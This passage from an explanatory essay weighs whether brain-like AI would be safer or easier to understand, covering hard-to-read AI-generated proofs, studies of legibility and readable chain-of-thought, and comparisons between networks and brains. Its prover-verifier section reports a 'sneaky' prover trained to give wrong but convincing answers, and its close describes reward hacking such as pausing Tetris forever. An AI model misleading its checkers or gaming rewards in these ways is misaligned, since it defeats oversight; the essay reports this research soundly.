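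It isn't yet clear how unfamiliar those ideas are. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in March Terence Tao expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams says the proof is too long and rough to tell whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He says that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares it to the massive search that beat Kasparov at chess. He also says that he is not a mathematician and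 that software produced his analysis automatically.

If Zador and Nuccio are right, the proof is hard to follow mainly because nobody knows enough of the areas it combines. Edward's story about the child and the chess player, who share every concept, describes the same obstacle. A brain-like AI that had studied all of number theory could also write proofs that its readers struggle to follow for this reason.

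### An unfamiliar idea, badly explained

The Unique Games proof came with a paper in English, but the paper did not make it easy to follow. The conjecture is about puzzles in which you color the points of a network. Each line between two points has a rule that allows only one color at one end for each color at the other. If you can satisfy every rule at once, a solution is easy to find, because one point's color determines the rest. The conjecture says that the puzzles become extremely hard if a few rules have to be broken. No efficient method could then reliably tell a puzzle where you can satisfy 99% of the rules from one where you can satisfy only 1%, unless efficient methods also existed for a huge class of other problems.

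The paper was one of several hundred that OpenAI released on October 6. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, and he published some of the messages she sent him as she read the proof. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out doing so. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main claims about one component, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

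She also found an idea she did not recognize. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a way of writing a message with so much repetition that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few bits. The standard one, the long code, turns a message with 10 possible values into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits, and a later "short code" needs far fewer. The new proof introduces a different code with a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

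Her messages describe two separate problems. A better writer could have collected the claims in one place and cited the right papers, but the code would still have been unfamiliar. Mathematicians do get used to strange constructions, though, and she had been reading for only a day. An LLM that had learned from human mathematics produced the proof, so learning from people does not limit a machine to ideas that experts find natural.

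### A proof that experts understood

Experts can sometimes absorb a machine's proof quickly, as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows. The conjecture is about formulas that turn a string of zeros and ones into a number between 0 and 1. If a formula is fairly simple and its output varies a good deal, then at least one digit in the string must have a substantial influence on the output. This matters for quantum computing because such formulas describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes after reading a limited part of its data. By following the influential digits, an ordinary computer can estimate that likelihood for most data without reading exponentially more of it than the quantum computer does.

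The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day, the system found a proof of a conjecture partly named after Aaronson. The proof has a Lean certificate. That same month, Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. This is one expert's report on a subject he knows very well, and it doesn't show how typical the case is. But it is enough to refute the idea that people can't follow proofs found by machines.

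Google DeepMind's result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is too recent to add much evidence. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. If you allow √−5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly the property fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each class group occurs. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that proved one case of the conjecture. At least one mathematician therefore followed the work as it happened, which may make it easier for others to follow now. The website Radar Digital reports that a computer checked the main theorems.

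The form of a proof also depends on what people ask for. Earlier in 2026, Claude offered to write up another result about the zeta function as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined how the work related to earlier research. So Alpöge's decision to release only code doesn't show that Claude can't write for human readers.

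### Does a proof need a reader?

When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts quickly came to believe it because of its high-level ideas, as Thurston pointed out. They were right about the ideas, although a referee's questions exposed a gap that took a year to repair. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were sure of every detail of the proof within a day but are still looking for the ideas behind it.

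The number theorist Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage (2026), a blogger and number theorist, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, saying that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer true. Persiflage argues that throwing the proof away would have helped nobody, but also tells students that understanding is the goal, and ends the post with "Now the work on RH can begin."

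The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Conrad in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that proofs are special because anyone can in principle check one alone, without trusting anybody else. That is a good account of why mathematicians value proofs, but the example of the finite simple groups shows that mathematicians already accept some that no single person has checked. Anyone with a computer can rerun the Lean checks. Whether to call the result a proof is partly a matter of definition, and people can know that the hypothesis is true without settling that question.

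The more serious problem is the number of proofs that people have yet to read. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, three days after the Riemann announcement. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding what he calls its right proof. They still have strong reasons to race. When rumors spread of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

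Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday that when a proof doesn't explain its result, mathematicians look for another one that does, and get almost as much credit for it. If people have trouble with an AI's proof, she expects them to try to prove the theorem themselves, with the advantage of knowing that it is true. But *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records William Thurston's view that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. His own early success had driven people out of a field, and AI could now do the same to many fields at once.

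### Rewarding only the right answer

One possible reason that AI systems write so obscurely, despite having learned from human writing, is that their developers reward them for being correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with a less heavily trained model.

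The researchers then trained the model against a checker that was much smaller than itself:

1. The small checker learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the checker.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong but still convince it.
4. The checker trains on the new solutions from both, and the cycle repeats.

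The training includes a sneaky prover because a checker that saw only honest solutions might learn to trust any that sounded confident. As training went on, the checker became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had trained only with the small checker. However, they got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, so the same method can teach a model to mislead people.

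Training for readability also limited the gains in accuracy. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. A developer who wants the strongest possible prover therefore has a reason to ignore readability, at least until the prover has found a proof.

The experiment used school problems, which are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and it tested whether people could check a solution, not whether they understood why it worked. The training also requires knowing which solutions are correct. In research mathematics, a developer could use Lean to check whether a proof is valid and a weaker model to judge whether it is readable, but no weaker model can easily judge whether a proof gives insight.

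### Does written reasoning stay readable?

LLMs that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and developers often reward only the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero almost entirely by rewarding its answers. The model's score on a difficult high-school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly less accurate.

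Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning illegible, especially on harder questions. The Claude models were an exception. The final answers stayed readable, even after pages of near-nonsense. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the illegibility may therefore be a harmless by-product of training.

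Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had an LLM rate how easily a person could follow the reasoning of several leading models on difficult questions, and the models scored highly, though an LLM may be able to follow text more easily than a person would. Still, the two studies are compatible if readability depends on how a developer trains its models, as Claude's results in Jose's study also suggest.

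The mathematics of 2026 suggests that an AI's finished text can be hard to follow, as well as its private reasoning. OpenAI released the Unique Games paper for people to read, but an expert still needed another AI to make sense of it.

### What this means for pure problem-solvers

Most of the systems behind these results are LLMs rather than pure problem-solvers. They learned from human mathematics and use definitions that people wrote, so their proofs aren't direct evidence of how hard a pure problem-solver's proofs would be to follow.

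They do suggest that human examples aren't enough to keep a machine's work readable once developers train it mainly to be right. A pure problem-solver would have had no human examples, so its proofs might well be stranger. This gives some support to Yamakawa's fourth premise. But training on human mathematics also enabled these systems to help people understand the work. Claude helped to cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its length within five days, Rubinstein used three AI systems to write his guide, and Moshkovitz could ask Astra what the Unique Games paper meant. The program that solved the Pythagorean triples problem had no such training and can't answer questions about its 200-terabyte proof.

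An LLM could read a pure problem-solver's proof and try to explain it to people. Yamakawa now wants a brain-like AI to do a similar job as an interpreter for superintelligence, but LLMs, which aren't designed to resemble the brain, have already started doing it for mathematics. They have the advantage that Lean can check whether their rewritten proof is valid, though it can't check whether their English explanation describes the proof correctly.

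## Do AI systems come to resemble brains without being built that way?

LLMs can help people with a strange proof partly because they learned human concepts from human text. Some researchers think that any network that deals with the world well enough will come to represent it much as a brain does, even without learning from human text. If they are right, Yamakawa's fourth premise is doubtful, because even a pure problem-solver would share some of people's ways of thinking. The choice between a brain-like design and an alien one would also matter less.

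### How to compare a network with a brain

A network represents a picture as a long list of numbers, one per unit, while a brain represents it in the firing of many cells. Nothing makes the 500th unit correspond to any particular cell, so researchers can't compare units with cells one by one.

One solution is to predict the brain's activity from the network's. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal with electrodes in its brain, or to a person in a scanner. For each cell or small patch of brain, they look for weights that make this formula as accurate as possible:

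predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

The researchers then test the formula on pictures they did not use to fit it. They use a simple weighted sum, known as a linear map, so that the network, rather than the formula, recognizes what is in the picture.

The other method compares which items each system treats as alike. Suppose three networks are shown pictures of a green lizard, a dog and a fern, and each network represents each picture with just two numbers. The similarity of two pictures is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For the lizard and the dog in network A, this gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9.

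| Network | Lizard | Dog | Fern | Lizard–dog similarity | Lizard–fern similarity | Dog–fern similarity | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 9 | 1 | 0 | Fern |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 | 9 | 0 | Dog |
| C | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0 | Fern |

A and C use different numbers, but the similarities between items are exactly the same in both. B gives more weight to being green than to being an animal, so it groups the lizard with the fern.

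The two methods can give different answers. If you divide A's first number by 3 and multiply its second by 3, you get B's numbers. A linear map therefore predicts B perfectly from A, even though the odd one out is different in each. So a network can predict someone's brain activity well and still group things differently from that person.

A common shortcut is to check only whether two networks agree on each picture's nearest neighbor. The lizard's nearest neighbor is the dog in A and the fern in B, but the dog and the fern both have the lizard as their nearest neighbor in either network. A and B therefore agree on two of the three pictures. Because each picture has only two possible neighbors, choosing at random would give agreement on half of the pictures on average.

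### Plato's cave

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph of a cup and a sentence about the cup are like two shadows of the same object, so a network that models either well enough should end up representing the cup.

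One proposed reason for convergence is that few representations suit many tasks. A network that only has to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones can rely on color. If it must also count them and judge whether they will fit in a box, fewer ways of representing tomatoes will work. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts convergence.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by checking which images each one represented as most similar. The networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. The researchers then compared vision networks with LLMs, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better an LLM was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision network also represented as similar.

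Some of this likeness may come from how the researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that on several common measures, networks with more units score as more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that pictures had the wrong captions, and counted only the likeness beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how close they were. In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking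 the best layer may itself have removed the trend, so overall convergence is still an open question.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that Huh and colleagues had used too few pictures, comparing the ten nearest neighbors of each picture in a set of 1,024 with captions. With the same set, Koepke and colleagues found that a vision network and an LLM shared about 1.4 neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. When the networks could choose from 15 million pictures, they shared only 0.08, which is still well above chance. The networks agreed on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. With so many cars to choose from, for example, the vision network may match a car with others in the same pose, while the LLM matches its caption with captions about the same model of car. The researchers also found that the trend towards greater likeness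 levels off for recent LLMs.

Broad categories might be enough for everyday conversation, since two people can talk about a car even if only one of them can tell car models apart. Such categories would help less with a superintelligence's finer distinctions.

Networks may also look alike because their designs are alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that LLMs with random, untrained settings scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, so training made them less alike on this measure. A network's size can inflate the measure, but the result is still a reason not to treat similarity between two LLMs as evidence that both have learned how the world is. A comparison with brains avoids this problem, because a brain doesn't have an LLM's architecture.

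### A sitcom in the scanner

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the idea that brains and neural networks are converging on the same model of reality: larger models should match brain recordings better than smaller ones, models trained on many tasks better than specialized ones, and models that handle several kinds of input better than those that handle only one.

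Some likeness between AI systems and brains is well established. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that activity in the brain's higher visual areas corresponds to the representations in LLMs, even though LLMs learn mostly from text. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, tested how well seven models that take in video, sound and text together could predict brain activity in scans of four people watching the sitcom Friends. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.34 to 0.38, so the models accounted for 11% to 15% of the variation. Noise in the scans limits how high any such score can go.

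For the three models tested further, the correlation was about 0.25 when they received only the transcript and 0.36 to 0.38 when they received all three kinds of input. This fits the third prediction, but the viewers had seen and heard the show, so a model with only the transcript lacked much of what they were reacting to. The more capable models were not reliably more brain-like, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, though seven models are too few to settle the matter.

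### What the brain bridge experiment controlled for

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve AI models by borrowing from the brain. A standard map divides the human cortex into seven networks, which handle functions such as vision, movement and attention. The researchers added one small module for each network to each of three existing models.

1. They divided the sitcom into eight-second windows and labeled each with the brain network that responded most in the viewers.
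2. An AI model wrote multiple-choice questions about the windows, each testing an ability linked to that window's brain network. There were 2,362 questions.
3. Each module practiced only the questions for its own brain network, by reinforcement learning.
4. The researchers attached the modules to the original model, which they left unchanged, and trained parts of them for one of five public benchmarks on sound, music and video.

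Accuracy on new questions rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 6.42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also attached modules of the same size that skipped the first three steps, started from random settings, and received the same training in the fourth. The brain-based modules beat these in 14 combinations and tied in one, with an average advantage of 3.26 points. So adding modules and training them for the benchmark explains only about half of the 6.42-point gain.

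The comparison with random modules doesn't rule out that any extra training would have helped, because the random modules never saw the sitcom questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training modules on the same questions sorted in some other way. If a random sorting worked just as well, the brain-based sorting would not explain the improvement. They have some evidence that the sorting matters. On the sitcom questions, steering each question towards the module for its own brain network gave scores 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than steering it towards the wrong one, although for one of the three models the difference could easily have been chance.

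The modules were trained on written questions about a television show. The scans supplied the labels and a signal that helped choose between modules, but saying that the modules learned from brain data would also be an overstatement.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to whether models come to resemble brains without being built to. They switched off the 98 features inside one unmodified model that best matched the viewers' brain activity, and the model's score on one benchmark fell from 61.3% to 51.7%. Switching off 98 other features that were about as active made almost no difference, so the features this model shared with brains helped it on the benchmark. In the other two models, however, switching off the brain-like features did no more harm than switching off the others.

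### Better at naming objects, worse at predicting monkeys

For several years, vision networks seemed to become more brain-like as they improved. Around 2014, researchers found that a network trained only to name objects responded to pictures much as cells do in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. More accurate networks also predicted those cells' responses better.

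That trend later reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings of brain cells in two monkeys. One network that named 74.3% of objects correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, predicted the cells' responses as well as another that named 84.9%. The most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, while the cells responded more to faces, objects and things that usually appear near faces. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the researchers had chosen brain areas that respond to faces, so this experiment would be weak evidence on its own.

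A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), found the same pattern in other data. Networks improved as models of the monkey cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. At their best, they explained roughly half of the variation in the cells' activity. A 2023 network that named objects better than people did was no better at predicting the cells' activity than a small one from 2019. Volunteers had also marked the parts of pictures that helped them recognize an object, but the more accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as background textures and even watermarks.

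The 2023 study included networks trained on much more varied data from the internet, and they did no better. This weakens one possible defense of the Platonic hypothesis, that naming objects is a single task and convergence needs many. Neither study tested the large multimodal models of 2026, so the decline may not have continued.

Linsley and his colleagues reversed the decline without changing the networks' design. During training, they penalized a network when it relied on parts of a picture that people had not marked. Six ordinary networks trained this way predicted the responses of the monkeys' cells better than any of the others. The researchers concluded that the networks' architecture was much less of a problem than their training. This counts against Yamakawa's third premise, at least for vision, because human examples made the networks resemble the brain in a way that their architecture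 had not.

An AI system modeled on part of the brain also doesn't necessarily resemble that part. Engineers originally modeled one common type of vision network on cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process what the eyes see. Yet *MAME*, a study that compared such a network with people, found that the two matched on high-level features of pictures but differed in the early processing, the part that biology had inspired.

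### Mistakes people would not make

People who work with a machine see its mistakes but rarely its internal activity. If a colleague can solve a hard equation, you assume she can count the cups on the table. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on 18 AI models, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word. Another asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam.

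The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly, and do so repeatedly. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. Rojas (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects.

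These figures make AI look stranger than it is, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model had failed it. More than half of the questions (316) include pictures, so it is not very surprising that most of the errors are perceptual. The exam is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes remain than of how common they are.

In a second collection of failures, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failing to infer something the picture didn't show, such as what had just happened, and only 5% to reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. This suggests that AI systems may be becoming more like one another without becoming more like people.

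On questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. People were right 87% of the time about which object was closer, against 94% for Astra, but only 71% of the time about whether something was within a given distance, against 86% for Astra. They often answered as if nothing in the scene had moved. In simulated scenes, people beat all the standard models. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but someone who assumed that the same things are hard for Astra and for people would often be wrong.

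### The same world or the same text?

A simpler explanation for why LLMs resemble people is that they learn from human text. People write using categories such as cups, debts and cousins, so a network that learns to predict their text will pick up those categories. On this view, the resemblance comes from imitation and tells us little about what a mind that did not learn from people would be like.

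The two explanations lead to different predictions about systems trained mostly by reinforcement learning. If the likeness comes from human text, it should fade as developers rely more on reward and less on text, and a system trained only to solve problems should resemble people only where its tasks require it. If the likeness comes from the world, such a system should come to resemble people anyway, as long as it has to deal with enough of the world. AlphaZero doesn't show which explanation is right, because it plays only board games, and even the Platonic hypothesis gives little reason to expect a program with so few tasks to think like a person.

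Text can't be the whole explanation, because networks that learned only to name objects could still predict, to some extent, the brain activity of monkeys, which don't read. But people took the photographs and chose the names, so even those networks learned from data that people had selected and sorted. Text does seem to add something. In the experiments by Huh and colleagues, vision networks trained with captions matched LLMs more closely than those trained on pictures alone.

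There is much less evidence on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-Omni that differ only in their later training, the stage at which developers usually apply reinforcement learning. One version is built to reason at length before answering. The two versions predicted brain activity equally well, so in this case the later training didn't reduce the resemblance. But both were first trained on the same large body of human material, and the test involved following a sitcom, which is very different from the problems on which reasoning models practice.

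A better test would be to train an agent by reward alone in a rich physical environment, without human text, pictures or demonstrations, and then compare it with brains. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for models that predict the results of actions, the kind of model such an agent would need. Until someone runs that test, Yamakawa's fourth premise remains largely untested for the kind of machine it is about.

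### Teaching a network what people find similar

Developers can also train AI systems to be more like humans. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, using the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. Before this training, one network represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit because of their color, texture or background.

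The researchers first adjusted a large vision network to imitate people's choices in an existing set of judgments about groups of three pictures. They then used this "teacher" network to generate judgments for a great many new groups, which would have been far too expensive to collect from people, and trained other networks on the results.

The effect was largest for broad distinctions, such as whether a lizard goes with a dog or a fern. The original networks agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of these questions, when guessing would give 33%. After training, they agreed on 66% to 69%. People agreed with one another only 62% of the time, so the trained networks predicted the typical answer better than another person would. They also became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer.

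The training also made the networks more useful. Given a single example of each category, they recognized new pictures better in 32 out of 40 tests. Their accuracy on photographs chosen because they fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two LLMs that handle pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better vision networks had before the extra training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained networks. Learning from an enormous amount of human text had not been enough to make them group pictures as people do. Both models are old, but if the result still holds for newer ones, developers who want this likeness will have to ask people for their judgments directly.

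More likeness to people is not always better, however. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision networks and found that those very like people or very unlike them learned better from a few examples than those in between. As a rough analogy, if a friend always agrees or always disagrees with you about films, you can use his opinion to predict your own, but you can't if he agrees half the time.

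The most human-like networks also performed better on misleading pictures and unfamiliar kinds of data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people is often enough for a network to learn well from little data, but isn't necessary. Their result concerns recognizing pictures, and nobody has shown that it applies to a whole AI system. If it did, a project that only partly succeeded in copying the brain could produce a machine that learns less well than one whose designers never tried to copy it.

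## Would a brain-like AI be easier to understand, or safer?

Developers might accept a brain-like machine that learned less well if it were safer or easier to understand. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that neuroscience could help with both. They point out that people cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate, and they attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. If engineers could transfer them to machines, the result might be "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". Yamakawa makes a similar claim. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on animals and people, the only existing examples of general intelligence.

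Mineault and his co-authors hope to improve three things:

- Robustness: an AI should behave sensibly when it meets something unlike its training data.
- Specification: it should do what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous.
- Assurance: people should be able to check that it works as intended.

Mineault illustrates the first in The Transmitter with a photo of his dog Marvin. A vision network correctly labels Marvin a chihuahua. After someone adds a carefully chosen pattern of noise, too faint for a person to notice, the network confidently labels him a microwave. People see the same dog in both photos, so they can't predict the mistake. A network that saw as people do would be easier to predict as well as harder to fool.

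### Copying how a monkey sees

One of the proposals is to copy this robustness from animals:

1. Researchers show an animal a great many pictures while they record cells in its visual cortex.
2. They train a network to predict each cell's response. Most of the network, called the core, serves all the cells. Each cell also has its own small set of weights, called a readout, for combining the core's outputs.
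3. The finished network is a "digital twin" of that part of the brain. It can predict how the cells would respond to new pictures, so researchers can run far more experiments on it than on the animal.
4. Researchers study the twin to find out why the animal's vision is so robust, or train an AI system to match the twin's internal activity.

Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies to estimate how much recording this would take. They found that the share of a cell's predictable activity that a twin captures rises with the recording time t roughly as follows:

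share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + c))

The constants a and c depend on the brain area. Each extra hour of recording eventually adds less. Extrapolating the curve suggests that it reaches 80% after about 3 hours for a monkey's primary visual cortex, 8 hours for a mouse's, and 26 hours for V4, a later visual area in monkeys. One session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours, so V4 would take several days. Researchers can save time by pooling data from several animals. One team trained a shared core on eight mice, then needed 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to match what took 76 minutes without it.

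These estimates are a best case, since the test pictures were similar to the training pictures. The paper calls the path to a human twin "more speculative".

Transferring the robustness to an AI looks harder than building the twin. Several teams have made vision networks harder to fool by training them with brain recordings from mice or monkeys, but most compared them with networks that had no other protection. Mineault and colleagues compared this approach with training directly on attacks, in a simulation where a network that already resisted attacks stood in for the brain and other networks learned from it. With the smallest set of training examples, ordinary training gave 45% accuracy under attack. Matching the internal activity of the stand-in network raised this to 62%, but training directly on attacks gave 68%. Doing both added at most one more point.

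In another simulation, the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, because real recordings are noisy. The benefit of imitation shrank and eventually vanished. The researchers are still optimistic that understanding how the brain achieves robustness could inspire better algorithms, but they see limited prospects for using brain data directly.

### Working out what the brain rewards

A second proposal addresses specification. If researchers knew what the human brain rewards, they might be able to give an AI similar rewards. They can't observe the rewards directly, but some dopamine neurons seem to signal the error δ in temporal-difference learning, and the equation for that error can be rearranged:

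r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

In the earlier example of the bell and the candy, the child values the candy at 0.75 by the third trial. The error at the taste is 0.25, and nothing follows it, so the reward must be 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. To do this with a real animal:

1. Researchers record its dopamine neurons while it makes choices.
2. They estimate what it expected before and after each event.
3. They calculate the reward from the equation.
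4. They repeat this in many situations and look for a rule that would produce those rewards.

Each step is difficult. Dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal, and researchers have to infer what the animal expected. The rule also keeps changing with the animal's needs and stage of life. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to one that has just drunk.

Researchers could also infer rewards from behavior alone, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. But different motives can explain the same behavior. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or be afraid of elevators. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining behavior with brain recordings, which might rule out some explanations, but current methods work only for simple situations.

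Brain recordings can also fit more than one explanation. In a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. A good match with the brain therefore doesn't show that the brain has the same objective as the network.

AGI might also arrive long before anyone works out what the brain rewards. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years. By one estimate, the computing power behind AI doubles every six to ten months, so it would double six to ten times in the same period.

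Even with better data, the authors advise against copying the whole brain. Like Arakawa, they warn that a naive copy would inherit people's faults. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi wouldn't solve this, because the copy could differ in some physical detail or have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. The authors recommend copying only selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation. But the more selective engineers are, the less experience with people helps predict what the machine will do.

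### Reasoning about a machine as if it were a person

Experience with people is most useful for predicting how a whole brain emulation would behave. Mineault and colleagues summarize three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking emulation might be safer than other routes to AGI. People could reason about an emulation as they do about one another. It should have human values. And it would require so much scanning equipment that people would know in advance it was coming.

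They also give objections to each. An emulation that ran much faster than a person might be hard to follow. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Cruder simulations could speed up the development of better ones, leaving people less time to prepare. They add that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that research towards brain emulation might first give engineers enough knowledge to copy some of the brain's mechanisms into a machine without fully understanding them. He thought this could be less safe than either an emulation, which would at least keep a person's motives, or an AI designed from scratch, whose designers might understand why they had included each part. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a harmless example of the problem, because its designers misjudged how much its brain-inspired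 structure contributed.

David Jilk, Randall O'Reilly and two colleagues were more optimistic in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argued that analogies with humans are inappropriate for most kinds of AGI but crucial for one that imitates the essential computations of human thought. For example, if neglect makes children withdrawn, it would be reasonable to ask whether neglect would do the same to such a machine. They also suggested that drives to interact with others may be essential for developing intelligence, and that designers could build on these drives to make the machine friendly. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk argued that no formula for rewards could capture human interests. He proposed making an AGI human-like throughout and raising it much like a child, in caring surroundings.

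### Human abilities with nonhuman motives

Byrnes wants people to prepare for brain-like AGI but doesn't recommend building it. He expects the most likely kind to have human-like abilities and radically nonhuman motives. In *Two subsystems*, he sorts the drives that developers could put in such an AGI's steering subsystem, which supplies rewards.

| Kind of drive | Examples | What Byrnes expects developers to do |
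|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, probably attention to human speech | Include it, because the system won't work otherwise |
| Human, but not needed for intelligence | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, fear of spiders | Leave it out at first, because nobody knows how the brain produces it |
| Not found in people | A drive to increase a bank balance | Include it, because it is easy to program and works at first |

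A developer who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it when a bank balance went up. This would work until the AI was clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank's website. Simple systems already exploit their rewards in this way. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

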